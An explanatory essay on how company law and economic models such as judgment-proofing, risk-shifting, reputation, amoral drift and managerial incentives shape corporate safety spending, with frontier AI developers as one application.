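# Profit pressure, safety and the public interest in shareholder-owned companies, including frontier AI developers

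## What company law asks of directors and shareholders

A business corporation is a legal person, separate from its investors. It can own a factory, sign contracts and go bankrupt in its own name. Investors supply capital in exchange for shares, a board of directors is in charge of the business, and managers appointed by the board run it day to day. Such companies operate chemical plants, airlines and oil rigs, and they now train most of the leading artificial intelligence (AI) models. Critics have long charged that these companies skimp on safety, or hide what they know about dangers, because their shareholders profit from it. Defenders answer that accidents, lawsuits and lost customers also cost shareholders money, so shareholders have their own reasons to want a safe product.

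Company law leaves that dispute open, but it determines who may tell a company to spend more on safety and who may punish it for spending too little. In the United States, Delaware's law matters most because a majority of large American companies are incorporated there (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024, *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*).

### Who controls a company

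Delaware's statute gives authority over the business to the board, not to the shareholders. Laster (2024), in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, an opinion of the state's specialist business court, calls this the bedrock of the system. Shareholders can't give managers orders, and they own shares rather than the company's assets. Stout (2013), in *The Dumbest Business Idea Ever. The Myth of Maximizing Shareholder Value*, describes a share as a contract with limited rights, mainly a vote on who sits on the board and a right to sue directors who breach their duties. Shareholders receive dividends only if the board decides to pay them. Strine (2017), in *Corporate Power is Corporate Purpose II*, written while he was chief justice of Delaware, adds a vote on mergers and other major transactions, and stresses that the statute gives rights of this sort only to shareholders, not to employees, customers or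 neighbours.

Shareholders also have limited liability, which means they can lose no more than they invested. If a company's plant explodes and the damages exceed everything the company owns, the victims normally can't collect the rest from its shareholders.

Shareholders can put pressure on directors even though their formal powers look weak. Stout points out that scattered investors find it very hard to remove a sitting board, but a bidder can buy control and replace the directors if the shares trade below what they might fetch under different management. Directors who want to keep their seats therefore have reason to keep the price up before any bidder appears. Boards also pay executives partly in shares and options, so executives gain when the price rises. Activist hedge funds buy a stake and push for changes. Stout's examples are large dividends, share repurchases, more debt and cuts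 to research, all of which can raise the price for a while and may hurt the company later. Safety spending is exposed to the same pressure because its cost appears in this year's accounts, while its benefit is preventing an accident that might otherwise happen perhaps ten years later.

Who the shareholders are also matters. Institutions such as pension and mutual funds held 67% of American public stock in 2010, according to a figure Strine cites, and they have no mandate to make moral or political judgments for the people whose savings they manage. Those people disagree about religion, wages and the environment, and Strine argues that the hope of a profit is about all they share as investors. A company with a dominant shareholder is different. According to the complaint in *McRitchie*, Mark Zuckerberg held 13.6% of Meta's equity but a majority of its votes, because his shares carried ten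 votes each.

### Shareholder primacy

Shareholder primacy is the view that directors should run a company for the financial benefit of its shareholders. Its best-known statement is the economist Milton Friedman's essay *A Friedman doctrine* (1970). Friedman starts from the premise that an executive is an employee of the company's owners and should do what they want, which is generally to make as much money as possible. If the executive instead cuts pollution by more than the law requires and by more than serves the company, shareholders pay through lower returns, customers through higher prices, or workers through lower wages. Friedman objects that the executive has then in effect levied a tax and decided how to spend it, without having been elected and with no particular competence in the public problem at hand. He also objects on practical grounds that shareholders may dismiss such an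 executive, and that customers and employees may leave for less scrupulous firms.

Critics of Friedman's doctrine, and some of its admirers, overlook its limits. Friedman requires companies to obey the law and "ethical custom", and to compete "without deception or fraud", so a firm that conceals a known hazard from its customers breaks the rule. He also doesn't object to spending that looks generous but pays for itself, such as amenities for a town where the company needs to recruit. The hard case is a harm that is legal, disclosed and profitable. The doctrine leaves the remedy to government, so its appeal depends a good deal on whether government can write adequate rules in time.

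Lawyers usually trace the idea that a company exists to make profits for its shareholders to *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (1919), a dispute over dividends. By July 1916 the Ford Motor Company had a surplus of almost $112 million and had just earned about $60 million in a year. Henry Ford, who owned 58% of the shares, stopped the special dividends, cut the price of a car from $440 to $360 and planned a huge expansion. He said he wanted to employ more men and spread the benefits of the industrial system. The Dodge brothers, who held a tenth of the shares, sued. The Michigan Supreme Court held that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders", and that directors may choose how to pursue that purpose but may not change it. It ordered a large dividend after calculating that the company would have nearly $30 million in cash and bonds left even if it paid for the whole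 expansion at once.

The same judges refused to stop the expansion, writing that they were "not business experts" and that plans must often be made for the long term. The case that gave rise to the slogan therefore also shows that the slogan applies to little of what a board does.

Roe, in *Dodge v. Ford: What Happened and Why?*, argues that Henry Ford had ordinary commercial motives. He had a lucrative monopoly to protect, he needed cash for the new River Rouge works, and he had raised wages partly to keep unions out. Saying so in court would have hurt the brand with workers and buyers. Rhee (2023), in *The Neoliberal Corporate Purpose of Dodge v. Ford and Shareholder Primacy*, rejects the claim that shareholder primacy has always guided American companies as "mythmaking". Stout agrees with Rhee on this point. In Stout's account, directors of large companies for most of the twentieth century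 also saw themselves as trustees for customers, employees and creditors, and shareholder primacy became the dominant business philosophy only after economists took it up in the 1970s.

### How much room directors have

Directors owe the company and its shareholders a fiduciary duty, the obligation of someone who manages another's property. Loyalty requires them to put the company and its shareholders ahead of themselves, and care requires them to inform themselves properly before deciding. Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that a board acted properly and don't ask whether its decision was a good one unless there is evidence of a conflict of interest, bad faith or a grossly careless process. *Back to Basics* (Will, 2026), a speech by a judge of the Delaware Court of Chancery, gives the usual reason for the rule, which is that directors would stop taking risks if every risk that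 turned out badly led to a lawsuit.

The rule allows a board to take costly safety precautions but doesn't require it to. A board that halts a production line for an expensive inspection can say that an accident would cost the company more, and no judge will check its calculation. The rule equally protects a board that considered the same inspection and declined it as poor value, provided the law didn't require the inspection.

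Directors' discretion has limits. In Will's view, they may serve the interests of employees, customers or the environment as "a means, but not an end", where shareholders also stand to benefit. Directors get into trouble when they reject that connection to shareholder benefit. In 2010 the Court of Chancery ruled on craigslist, a classified-advertising site whose controlling owners had little interest in making money from it and had adopted a takeover defence against their minority shareholder, eBay. Skadden's *The eBay Decision* (2010) reports that the court held directors cannot use such a defence to protect a strategy that "openly eschews stockholder wealth maximization". The judge wrote, in a passage reproduced in *The Corporate Objective after eBay v. Newmark* (2017), that directors who have chosen a for-profit form must promote the company's value for its shareholders.

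A sale narrows directors' choices much further. Under the *Revlon* decision of 1986, once a board has put control of the company up for sale, it must get shareholders the best price. Miller (2023), in *Delaware Law Requires Directors to Manage the Corporation*, explains that almost any expense might benefit shareholders in the long run, but shareholders who are about to be cashed out will not share in those later gains. Directors who would prefer a lower bid from a more safety-minded buyer can therefore say little to justify it.

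Scholars dispute whether all this adds up to a duty to maximise profit. In *The Shareholder Value Myth*, Stout (2012) says that American law imposes no "enforceable legal duty" on directors of public companies to maximise profits or share price. Stout had already maintained that no modern jurisdiction follows the rule in the Ford case, in a debate published as *Dodge v. Ford and the Proper Purpose of a Corporation* (Stout and Macey, 2008). Strine would like the law to be as Stout describes it, but denies that it is. Critics of shareholder primacy often point to companies such as Hobby Lobby, a retail chain whose owners run it on religious principles. Strine replies that boards follow whoever elects them, so Hobby Lobby's board does exactly what its controlling shareholders want, and some 13,000 employees got no say. Elsewhere, Strine calls it "injurious to social welfare" to tell directors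 they can simply do the right thing, because that distracts from changing who holds the power (quoted in Bainbridge, 2022, *Why We Should Keep Teaching Dodge v. Ford Motor Co*).

The two sides disagree less in substance than their tone suggests. Laster distinguishes the standard of conduct, which is what directors ought to do, from the standard of review, which is the test a court applies afterwards. Strine is mostly right about the standard of conduct, and Stout is mostly right about the standard of review. No court is likely to punish a board for a generous safety budget that it defends as good for the company, so a director who says the law forced a cut is almost always wrong. Directors still face pressures outside the courtroom. They may also believe their duty is stricter than it is, which would affect their decisions as much as a real duty would.

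One part of fiduciary law, the oversight duty, bears directly on safety. Named after a 1996 case about the health-care company Caremark, it requires directors to make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's central risks. They breach it if they never try to set up a system that would bring such risks to their attention, or if they knowingly ignore the warnings it produces. Carelessness isn't enough, because the failure has to amount to bad faith. The *Caremark* court called this perhaps the "most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on. Some claims get past the first stage, as one did against Boeing's directors after two 737 MAX airliners crashed. Will complains that plaintiffs now try to blame directors whenever something bad happens to a company. Even a successful suit compensates only the company, so the people it injured have to rely on other law.

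### Harm to outsiders

An externality is a cost or benefit of a company's activity that falls on people outside the transaction. Laster gives the example of a factory that can use either a cheap process that pollutes heavily or a more expensive one that pollutes less. The owners keep all the extra profit from the cheap process but bear only a small part of the damage, which is spread across the surrounding community. They therefore gain by polluting unless regulation, a tax or liability for damages removes that gain.

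The plaintiff in *McRitchie* tried to use company law to make directors answer for externalities. He argued that most of Meta's investors own shares in hundreds of companies, so their wealth depends on the whole economy, and directors who harm the economy for Meta's benefit harm their own shareholders. He also contrasted the $5 billion Meta said it spent on safety with the $44 billion it spent buying back shares in 2021. Laster dismissed the case without deciding whether the allegations were true. He held that directors owe their duty to shareholders as investors in that one company, so losses elsewhere in their portfolios don't count. He added that founders who want a wider duty can write one into the company's charter, but the court can't impose it.

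### The public benefit corporation

Delaware also offers a legal form for companies with a social aim, the public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial returns, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit named in its charter. The AI developer Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. The form protects directors from accusations of disloyalty when they give up some profit for safety.

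Public benefit corporation law permits directors to balance profit against the public interest, but it does much less to compel them. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and Delaware requires them to hold a minimum stake. People endangered by the company cannot sue under the statute, even when the charter names their welfare as the company's purpose. Courts also apply the business judgment rule to the balancing, so an informed board without a conflict of interest will nearly always win. The Harvard Law Review chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* finds very little litigation of this kind. This is probably also because shareholders who profit from a risky product have little reason to pay lawyers to restrain it. McDonnell and Rozenshtein conclude that a company can use the public benefit as a pretext and pursue profit as before, and that nothing in the legal form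 is likely to stop it.

### Three explanations for an unsafe decision

Suppose a company skips a test, the product fails and people die. At least three different causes could lead to this, so the shareholders are not necessarily to blame.

One possible cause is pressure from shareholders. Managers may have skimped on safety because the owners stood to gain, or because investors would have punished a fall in profits. If so, a firm in the same market with different owners, such as a charitable foundation or the state, should have behaved better, and safety should worsen when investors press harder for profit.

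Competition and scarce money can do the same damage in organizations without shareholders. A public hospital with a shrinking budget puts off maintenance, and a nonprofit laboratory that fears losing its lead to a rival may hurry its tests. McDonnell and Rozenshtein raise the problem that a cautious AI developer achieves little if others rush ahead, and may have to imitate them to keep its engineers and raise capital. Changing one company's charter would not remove that pressure, but a rule that bound all the competitors might. The effects of competition are hard to separate from those of shareholder pressure, because a firm without profit-seeking owners may be racing against firms that have them.

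Accidents can also result from plain error. Engineers misread data, a warning goes to the wrong person, or everyone underestimates a new danger. Such a mistake may cost the owners far more than the test would have, and government agencies make such mistakes too. A ruinous outcome doesn't prove error, however, since the company may have taken a gamble that looked profitable beforehand. The best evidence is usually what people inside the company knew and wrote down before the accident, but even that can mislead, because a manager whose bonus depends on a launch date may sincerely find the warning unconvincing.

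## Models of owners who gain when safety is neglected

Shareholders are to blame for an unsafe decision only if they stood to gain from it. They may not have, since a bad accident can cost them everything they invested. Economists have worked out when shareholders do gain, mostly with simple models in which a company weighs the cost of a precaution against what an accident would cost it.

### The basic model

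Let x be the amount a company spends on safety, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and L the amount the company expects to pay if the accident happens. More spending lowers the chance of an accident, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. A company that wants to keep its total costs down chooses the x that minimizes x + p(x)L. It keeps spending until one more dollar on safety would save only one dollar in expected payments.

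Society faces the same problem, except that L is replaced by the total harm to everyone. If L equals the total harm, the company's choice is also best for society. If L is smaller, a dollar spent on safety saves the company less than it saves society, so the company spends too little on safety.

Suppose a company can pay $0.5 billion for a safety programme that cuts the chance of a $100 billion disaster from 2% to 1%. The expected harm falls from $2 billion to $1 billion, so the programme saves society twice what it costs. A company that was sure it would have to pay promptly for the entire disaster would buy the programme out of self-interest. Defenders of shareholder-run companies have something like this in mind when they say that accidents cost the owners money too. Their argument depends on how close the company's own loss from the disaster, L, comes to $100 billion.

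### When the harm exceeds what the company owns

A company is judgment-proof when the damages for a harm exceed its assets, so it can't pay them in full. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains that someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates a $100,000 liability exactly like one that creates a $30,000 liability, because either one takes everything. When a company causes the harm, limited liability caps the damages that can be collected at the company's own assets.

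If the company in the example has assets of $20 billion, the safety programme saves it 1% of that, or $0.2 billion, so it declines to spend $0.5 billion on the programme. Its shareholders gain $0.3 billion on average, while the victims can expect another $0.8 billion in uncompensated losses. Society as a whole is $0.5 billion worse off. The company would need assets of about $50 billion before the programme paid for itself.

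Low assets can also lead a company into a business it should stay out of. Shavell's example is an electric utility worth $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. In the running example, suppose the risky product earns the company $1 billion and benefits nobody else. Even with the safety programme, the product costs society $1.5 billion (the programme plus the remaining expected harm), so nobody should make it. But the company skips the programme and expects to pay only $0.4 billion (2% of $20 billion), which leaves an expected profit of $0.6 billion.

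All this assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. If a court would treat the safety programme as proper care, buying it saves the company the full $0.4 billion it otherwise expects to pay, instead of half. That saving still doesn't justify the programme for a company with $20 billion in assets, but it would for one with more than $25 billion. Shavell concludes that a shortage of assets distorts care less under negligence than under strict liability. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* reaches the opposite conclusion for precautions that require money rather than effort, because money spent on safety is no longer available to victims. In the example this effect is tiny, since the programme uses only a fortieth of the company's assets.

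A judgment-proof company has little reason to buy insurance. A fair premium for $100 billion of cover would be $2 billion without the safety programme, and four fifths of that would pay for losses the company could otherwise leave to the victims. Governments can make cover compulsory. If the insurer can check that the programme is in place, it can charge $1 billion less, and the company has the right incentive again. If the insurer can't check, compulsory cover may do harm, because the company no longer risks even its own $20 billion. Shavell expects insurers to do better at verifying equipment than at judging how well a utility trains its operators.

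Another remedy is to require a minimum level of assets before a company may enter a dangerous business. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, objects that this can shut out firms that ought to be allowed in. A small chemical plant might cause several million dollars of damage in the worst case but only $100,000 on average, and its owner might gladly pay the $100,000. Direct safety regulation doesn't depend on a company's assets, but it works only as far as the regulator knows what to require. And a company that obeys every rule still doesn't pay for the remaining risk, so it may make too much of a dangerous product.

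### Harm that nobody traces, or that the company pays for late

A rich company may also expect to pay too little, because victims may never discover who hurt them. If they have a 40% chance of tracing the disaster to the company, its expected liability is only 40% of the full amount, and the programme saves it an expected $0.4 billion. The programme pays for itself only if the chance of tracing the disaster to the company is above one half.

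Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, complain that economists had used the same labels for injurers who can't pay and injurers who don't get caught. The distinction matters because a court can make up for a 50% chance of escape by doubling the damages for injurers who are caught, but doubling the damages has no effect on a company that couldn't pay the original amount.

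Delaying a payment reduces what it costs the company in today's money. Suppose the company will certainly pay the full $100 billion, but 20 years after the disaster. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a dollar due in 20 years is worth about 15 cents today, so the programme saves the company about $0.15 billion. A rate of 10% is arguably too high for a debt that is certain. At 4% the saving rises to $0.46 billion, which is still less than the programme costs. The company buys the programme only if the rate is below about 3.5%. Courts could cancel the effect of delay by adding interest from the date of the harm at the company's own discount rate.

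| What the company expects to pay for the disaster | What the $0.5 billion programme saves it | Its choice |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion, at once and for certain | $1 billion | Buys |
| $100 billion, with a 40% chance of being traced | $0.4 billion | Declines |
| $20 billion, all that it owns | $0.2 billion | Declines |
| $100 billion, 20 years later, discounted at 10% | $0.15 billion | Declines |
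| $20 billion, 40% chance, 20 years later | $0.01 billion | Declines |

These discounts multiply, as the last row shows. A company that would save $1 billion under full and prompt liability saves about $12 million when all three apply.

Companies can also influence the discounts. Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, argue that polluters lengthen the delay on purpose, for instance by paying some victims more in return for secrecy, so that other victims don't learn what made them ill. They estimate that delay alone cut the value of the chemical company DuPont's eventual penalties to about a tenth of their face value. They add that heavier penalties may backfire, because they give a company more reason to hide what it knows.

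### Shifting risk to lenders and victims

The same reasoning applies to lenders, the case in which economists first examined it closely. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*, ask why nobody lends $100 million to a firm whose owner has put in $10,000. They answer that the owner would favour long shots, because he would keep nearly all the winnings if the gamble succeeded, while the lenders would bear nearly all the loss if it failed. They compare this to playing poker with borrowed money while risking only a very small stake of one's own.

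A simple example shows how this can make a bad project attractive to shareholders. A company owes its lenders $100 and must choose between two projects. The safe one returns $110 for certain, which leaves $10 for the shareholders. The risky one returns either $180 or $20 with equal chances, an average of $100. The shareholders then get either $80 or nothing, an average of $40, and the lenders get either $100 or $20, an average of $60. Switching to the risky project therefore lowers the average total return by $10 but raises the shareholders' average return by $30, because the lenders lose $40 on average. In Jensen and Meckling's terms, shareholders hold an option to buy the company back from its lenders by repaying the debt, and options become more valuable as the outcome becomes more uncertain.

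But lenders can foresee the switch and pay less for the company's bonds, or write conditions into the loan and check that the company keeps to them. If lenders judge the risk correctly, they don't lose on average, and the owner bears the cost by paying more to borrow. Economists have since disputed who bears this cost. According to *On Defining the Agency Costs of Debt*, some later models put it on the bondholders and others split it.

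People who live near a chemical plant are in a worse position than its bank. If the plant explodes, they become creditors of the company, but they never agreed to lend to it and had no chance to charge interest for the risk, insist on inspections or refuse. The price mechanism that protects lenders from risk-shifting therefore doesn't protect accident victims. A bank that fears for its own loan may help them indirectly by demanding safety measures. But a bank that holds the company's best assets as security has less reason to do so, because it can expect to be repaid before the victims. If the company in the example borrowed $15 billion on those terms and paid the money out to its shareholders, only $5 billion would remain for victims to claim, and the safety programme would save the company just $0.05 billion.

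There is still a good reason for limited liability. Jensen and Meckling point out that without it, every General Motors shareholder would have to keep track of the company's debts and of all the other shareholders' wealth, in case the others couldn't pay their part. That would make it hard to run large companies with millions of small investors. But they also write that limited liability shifts the risk rather than removing it.

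### When reputation protects quality

A company that no court could punish might still behave well to keep its customers. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when this motive is enough. Their model leaves out the law and assumes that managers don't value honesty for its own sake. In the model, customers can't judge a product's quality until they have bought it, but they then tell one another everything they learn. A company that sells one bad batch as good therefore loses all future sales of good products.

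Even if every customer hears about cheating, good products aren't guaranteed. Under ordinary competition the price just covers costs, so a company gives up no extra profit by losing future sales, and it does better to cheat once and leave. Cheating becomes unprofitable only if the profits the company would lose on future sales, discounted to the present, exceed the one-time gain. Customers therefore have to pay more than the cost of a good product, a premium that Klein and Leffler liken to protection money. At an interest rate of 10%, a company that could save $500 million by cheating once stays honest only if honesty earns it at least $50 million a year in extra profit.

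Competitors will want a share of that premium. They can't win customers by cutting the price, because buyers would take a low price as a sign of cheating, so they spend on things that lose their value if the company is disgraced, such as a famous logo or an expensive shopfront. The risk of losing that investment then discourages cheating. Reputation protects customers less when interest rates are high, because future profits count for less. It doesn't protect them at all if everyone knows when a company will close. The company has no reason to be honest in its last year, and customers who foresee this won't pay extra in the year before either.

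Rare disasters fit the model badly even when the victims are customers. Buyers soon find out that a hamburger is poor, but they can't tell a product with a 2% chance of catastrophe from one with a 1% chance until the catastrophe happens. Since the safety programme lowers that chance by one percentage point, the business lost after a disaster would have to be worth $50 billion to justify the programme's cost, which is more than a company worth $20 billion can lose. If the $20 billion already includes the value of future sales, shareholders' combined loss from victims' damages and departing customers can't exceed that amount.

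In Klein and Leffler's model, the threat of losing customers doesn't deter a company from harming other people, because customers leave only when they get less than they paid for. A refinery that poisons the next town's water sells the same petrol as a clean one, so it loses no future profit and keeps whatever it saves by polluting. Some drivers might boycott the refinery out of conscience, but they would have to find out which refinery supplied their filling station and perhaps pay more elsewhere, with no benefit to themselves. Shapira and Zingales conclude that reputation deters harms that are immediate, concentrated and certain, but not those that are delayed, dispersed and probabilistic. Many of the harms that people fear from industry, and from AI, are of the second kind.

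### Shareholders who care about the harm

The models so far assume that owners want only money, but real shareholders also give to charity, buy electric cars and worry about their neighbours. According to Friedman's doctrine, shareholders who dislike the side effects of how a company makes its profits can spend their dividends on correcting them.

Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, accept this argument for charitable gifts. A shareholder can give a dollar away as cheaply as the company can, so the company may as well pay it out. But the argument fails when the company can avoid a harm more cheaply than its shareholders can undo it. Their example is Walmart's sale of high-capacity magazines of the sort used in mass shootings. Shareholders could donate the profit on those sales to gun-control campaigns, but not selling the magazines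 would probably be more effective. In the disaster example, shareholders who receive an extra $0.3 billion because the company skipped the safety programme cannot buy the programme themselves, and their money cannot reverse the deaths if a disaster happens.

They model this as a choice between two ways of running a company, "clean" and "dirty". Dirty earns more but damages outsiders. Each shareholder gives outsiders' losses a weight between zero and one, relative to profit, and votes for clean if that weight exceeds the extra profit divided by the damage. If clean earns $100, and dirty earns $150 but does $60 of damage, the weight must exceed five sixths, so only very public-spirited shareholders would choose clean. The threshold is lower in the disaster example, where the extra profit is $0.3 billion and the uncompensated harm is $0.8 billion. Shareholders there would vote for the safety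 programme if they gave outsiders' losses a weight above three eighths.

Hart and Zingales therefore want directors to pursue shareholders' welfare rather than the market value of the shares, and to learn what shareholders want by letting them vote on broad policy. They also doubt Friedman's reliance on government, because politics often works badly and some aims, such as treating workers with dignity, are hard to write into regulations.

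Their proposal helps outsiders only as far as shareholders care about them. They concede that shareholders may disagree so much that profit alone is the best workable goal, and that managers could use ethics as an excuse to do what they want. *The New Corporate Governance* (2022) pointed to a dramatic rise in shareholder campaigns on environmental and social questions, some of which might lower a company's market value. This was evidence that shareholders care at least somewhat about outsiders. That support may have peaked, however, since *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes a later backlash that led many companies to retreat from environmental and social commitments.

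### Amoral drift

Even a company whose shareholders would all vote to operate cleanly may end up operating dirty. Hart and Zingales call this amoral drift, and in their model it happens through takeovers. For example, a company might be able to earn $100 clean or $150 dirty. A bidder who cares only about money offers $120 for the company and announces that, once in control, he will force out the remaining shareholders at a price that values it at only $110.

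Each small shareholder knows that her decision will almost certainly not determine whether the bid succeeds, so she doesn't feel responsible for the outcome. If the bid succeeds, she gets $120 by selling and $110 by holding out. If it fails, she has sold for $120 and can buy back in at $100. Selling is better for her in both cases, so she sells, and so does everyone else. The bidder makes $30, and the company turns dirty against the wishes of most of its former shareholders.

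Public-spirited bidders have no comparable incentive to buy dirty companies and clean them up. A bidder would have to pay $150 for a company that would be worth $100 once clean, and each person who wants this done would rather someone else paid for it. This asymmetry depends on the assumption that people feel bound to do right when a decision is theirs but don't go looking for such decisions. Hart and Zingales cite a study in which 10% to 25% of households didn't answer the door after a warning that a fundraiser might call. They acknowledge that an earlier model, in which people enjoy having done good, predicts that public-spirited bidders do buy dirty companies and reform them.

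American law has made such takeovers harder. Delaware's courts have made it hard to pay the holdouts much less than the original offer. Most boards can also adopt a "poison pill", a defence that makes a hostile purchase ruinously expensive, so in effect a bidder has to win a shareholder vote first. When shareholders vote, they again feel responsible for the outcome. Activist funds also need other shareholders' votes, so they are less dangerous to a clean company than a bidder would be. Hart and Zingales think some drift continues because directors and fund managers wrongly believe that the law obliges them to maximise value. The Harvard Law Review chapter on amoral drift describes another cause, which doesn't require a bidder. Employees and corporate partners of AI start-ups often hold claims on future profits, so they have the same financial reason as shareholders to push a cautious board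 aside.

A founder who wants the company to stay clean has several options, each with a drawback. She can keep shares with extra votes, but the company then depends on her judgment. She can write a mission into the charter, but Hart and Zingales doubt that courts would enforce it, because courts rarely question boards' decisions. She can also let a board of like-minded people choose its own successors, as charitable foundations do, but this may keep incompetent managers in place.

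Competition can make good behaviour easier, although people usually assume that it drives it out. When falling prices have nearly wiped out the profit from the dirty method, shareholders give up little by refusing to use it. But if a dirty rival would take over the market, refusing may prevent no harm at all. Hart and Zingales leave open whether it is acceptable to do a bad thing that someone else would otherwise do.

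### Investors who own the whole market

Investors who care only about their own returns might still want safety if they own shares in almost every listed company. A pension fund with such a portfolio may own a polluter, the fishing company downstream and the insurer that pays for the damage, so it may lose elsewhere what the polluter saves by neglecting safety. The court in *McRitchie* refused to hold directors liable for such losses, but investors can still vote and lobby with their whole portfolio in mind.

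In the disaster example, skipping the safety programme makes the company's shareholders $0.3 billion better off in total and adds $0.8 billion to the victims' uncompensated losses. A fund that owns the same share of every listed company should therefore want the programme if more than three eighths of that added loss falls on other listed companies. A financial crash or a computer failure that stops trade might well meet that test. Deaths and illness mostly wouldn't, because the worst of the loss doesn't reduce any company's profits. Harm to poor countries or to people not yet born hardly counts in the fund's calculation.

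Another reply is that investors who own shares across the whole market may want things that the public doesn't. Hart and Zingales note that managers who served such investors would avoid some wasteful conflicts between companies, but could also exploit the companies' joint monopoly power without making an agreement that antitrust law could punish. An investor who owns shares in two rival developers would want them to stop compromising safety to beat each other, and for the same reason would want them to stop competing on price.

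Diversification can also make investors less careful. A founder whose whole fortune is in one company may fear losing it and pay for more safety than the average return justifies. A fund with a thousand holdings loses little if one fails, so it will look at the average return, as the company does in the basic model. For a judgment-proof company whose victims own no shares, the average return is higher without the safety programme.

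## Models of managers pressed by investors and rivals

Shareholders gain from unsafe decisions when somebody else pays for the accident, but managers sometimes neglect safety even when their shareholders would lose by it. Shareholders don't see most of what managers do, so they reward what they can see, and that may lead a manager to cut a precaution the shareholders would have wanted to keep. Competition can also lead managers to neglect safety, because they may feel unable to slow down alone even if every company in the market would be better off going slower.

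### Bonuses for output

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start from a dispute over tying teachers' pay to their pupils' test scores. Such bonuses may make teachers work harder, but may also make them drop whatever the tests don't cover, such as curiosity or clear writing. Similarly, factory workers paid by the piece produce more pieces, but quality falls or the machines wear out.

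In the model, an employee divides her attention between two tasks, and her employer can measure only one of them. She doesn't mind working up to a certain limit, so on a fixed salary she will work that much and divide her time as the employer asks. If the employer pays a bonus for the measurable task, she works longer but also shifts attention to it from the other task.

Suppose a plant manager will work 50 hours a week for a salary. Each weekly hour she spends on output earns the owners $1 million a year. An accident would cost them $200 million, and spending ten hours a week on safety cuts the yearly chance of one from 20% to 2%. If she spends 40 hours on output and ten on safety, the owners make $40 million minus an expected accident loss of $4 million, or $36 million. If they offer a bonus for output, she works 55 hours and spends them all on output. The owners then make $55 million minus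 an expected loss of $40 million, or $15 million before paying the bonus. That is $21 million less than they made without the bonus, although output is more than a third higher.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the work is worthless without the unmeasured task, the employer does best to pay a fixed salary, even if it could measure output perfectly. More generally, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the bonus should be for any other task that competes with it for time.

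The owners could pay the manager a bonus for each year without an accident. Suppose ten hours spent on output earn her an extra $100,000, while ten hours of safety work raise the chance of an accident-free year by 18 percentage points. The bonus would have to be about $560,000 to make the safety work equally attractive. If those hours lowered the chance of a disaster by only one percentage point, as the safety programme in the earlier example did, the bonus would have to be $10 million, and she would collect it nearly every year whether or not she had done the work. Such bonuses therefore work much better against frequent injuries than against rare disasters.

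The model's result depends on the two tasks competing for the employee's attention. If they help each other, for example because a well-maintained machine also produces more, a bonus for output can improve safety. The assumption that any bonus, however small, draws away all of the employee's attention is also extreme, since most managers don't want their decisions to kill anyone. But Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a practical remedy, which is to give one person the measurable tasks and a strong bonus, and another person the unmeasurable tasks and a salary. A safety inspector whose pay doesn't depend on production is an example of the second role.

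The model also applies to organisations without shareholders. Its leading example is a school, and a state-owned railway that pays its managers for punctuality could neglect track maintenance in the same way.

### Short horizons

Investors also reward what they can measure. Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, shows how this can push managers to sacrifice future earnings even when investors understand exactly what the managers are doing. Many economists had thought this impossible, reasoning that a manager who wants a high share price has no reason to inflate this year's earnings if investors can't be fooled.

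In Stein's model, a company's earnings have a lasting part and a temporary part, and nobody can observe them separately. Investors therefore use this year's earnings to forecast later ones. A manager can raise this year's earnings by skipping a useful expense, but this reduces next year's earnings by more. Investors can't see her do it. She owns shares and expects to sell some soon, perhaps because a takeover would force her to.

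Suppose a manager can skip $10 million of maintenance this year and pay $14 million for repairs next year. At a discount rate of 10%, the repairs cost $12.7 million in today's money, so skipping the maintenance loses the company $2.7 million. She expects to sell a tenth of her shares this year. Each extra dollar of earnings this year raises investors' forecast of earnings in every later year by 30 cents.

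If investors trust her to do the maintenance, skipping it raises their forecast by $3 million a year, which adds $30 million to the company's market value. In proportion to her holding, she gains the $10 million the company pays out now and a tenth of the $30 million, or $13 million in all. She bears the later repairs only on the nine tenths of her shares she keeps, which comes to about $11.5 million, so she skips the maintenance.

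Now suppose investors expect her to skip the maintenance, so they subtract $10 million from reported earnings before making their forecast. If she does the maintenance, they still subtract the $10 million, conclude that the business has weakened, and mark the company down by $30 million. Doing the maintenance would cost her $13 million and save her $11.5 million, so she still skips it. Investors price the shares correctly, but the company keeps wasting money. Each year it saves $10 million and pays $14 million for the previous year's neglect, so its earnings are $4 million lower than if it had never skipped maintenance. Stein compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both do better by cooperating, but each gains by not cooperating.

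Stein also derives how much waste the manager will accept. Let r be the discount rate, f the fraction of shares she expects to sell, and a the effect of a dollar of current earnings on the forecast for each later year. She skips spending as long as each dollar saved costs less next year than

(1 + r)/(1 − f) × (1 + fa/r).

With the numbers above, this is $1.59, but shareholders who keep their shares would want her to stop at $1.10. If she expects to sell no shares, f is zero and the two figures are the same.

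The pressure affects only spending that investors can't identify. They would notice if a company cancelled a new factory, but they can't easily tell a cut in training or a hurried inspection from an improvement in efficiency. Much safety spending is similarly hard to identify. Publishing safety spending as a separate item might protect some of it, though Stein doubts that accounts can ever completely separate investment from running costs.

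Young companies may escape the pressure. If future profits depend on a product that doesn't exist yet, investors learn little from current earnings, and a is close to zero. The manager in the example would then do the maintenance, because she would accept a later cost of no more than $1.22 per dollar saved. Stein reports a joke among analysts of high-tech start-ups that they don't worry about current earnings until those earnings turn positive. But investors still have to judge a start-up by some other measure. Aghion and Stein (2008) treat a firm's choice between growth and profit margins as a multitask problem in which the stock market can shift its emphasis from one to the other. A company valued for its growth would have reason to cut anything that delays growth.

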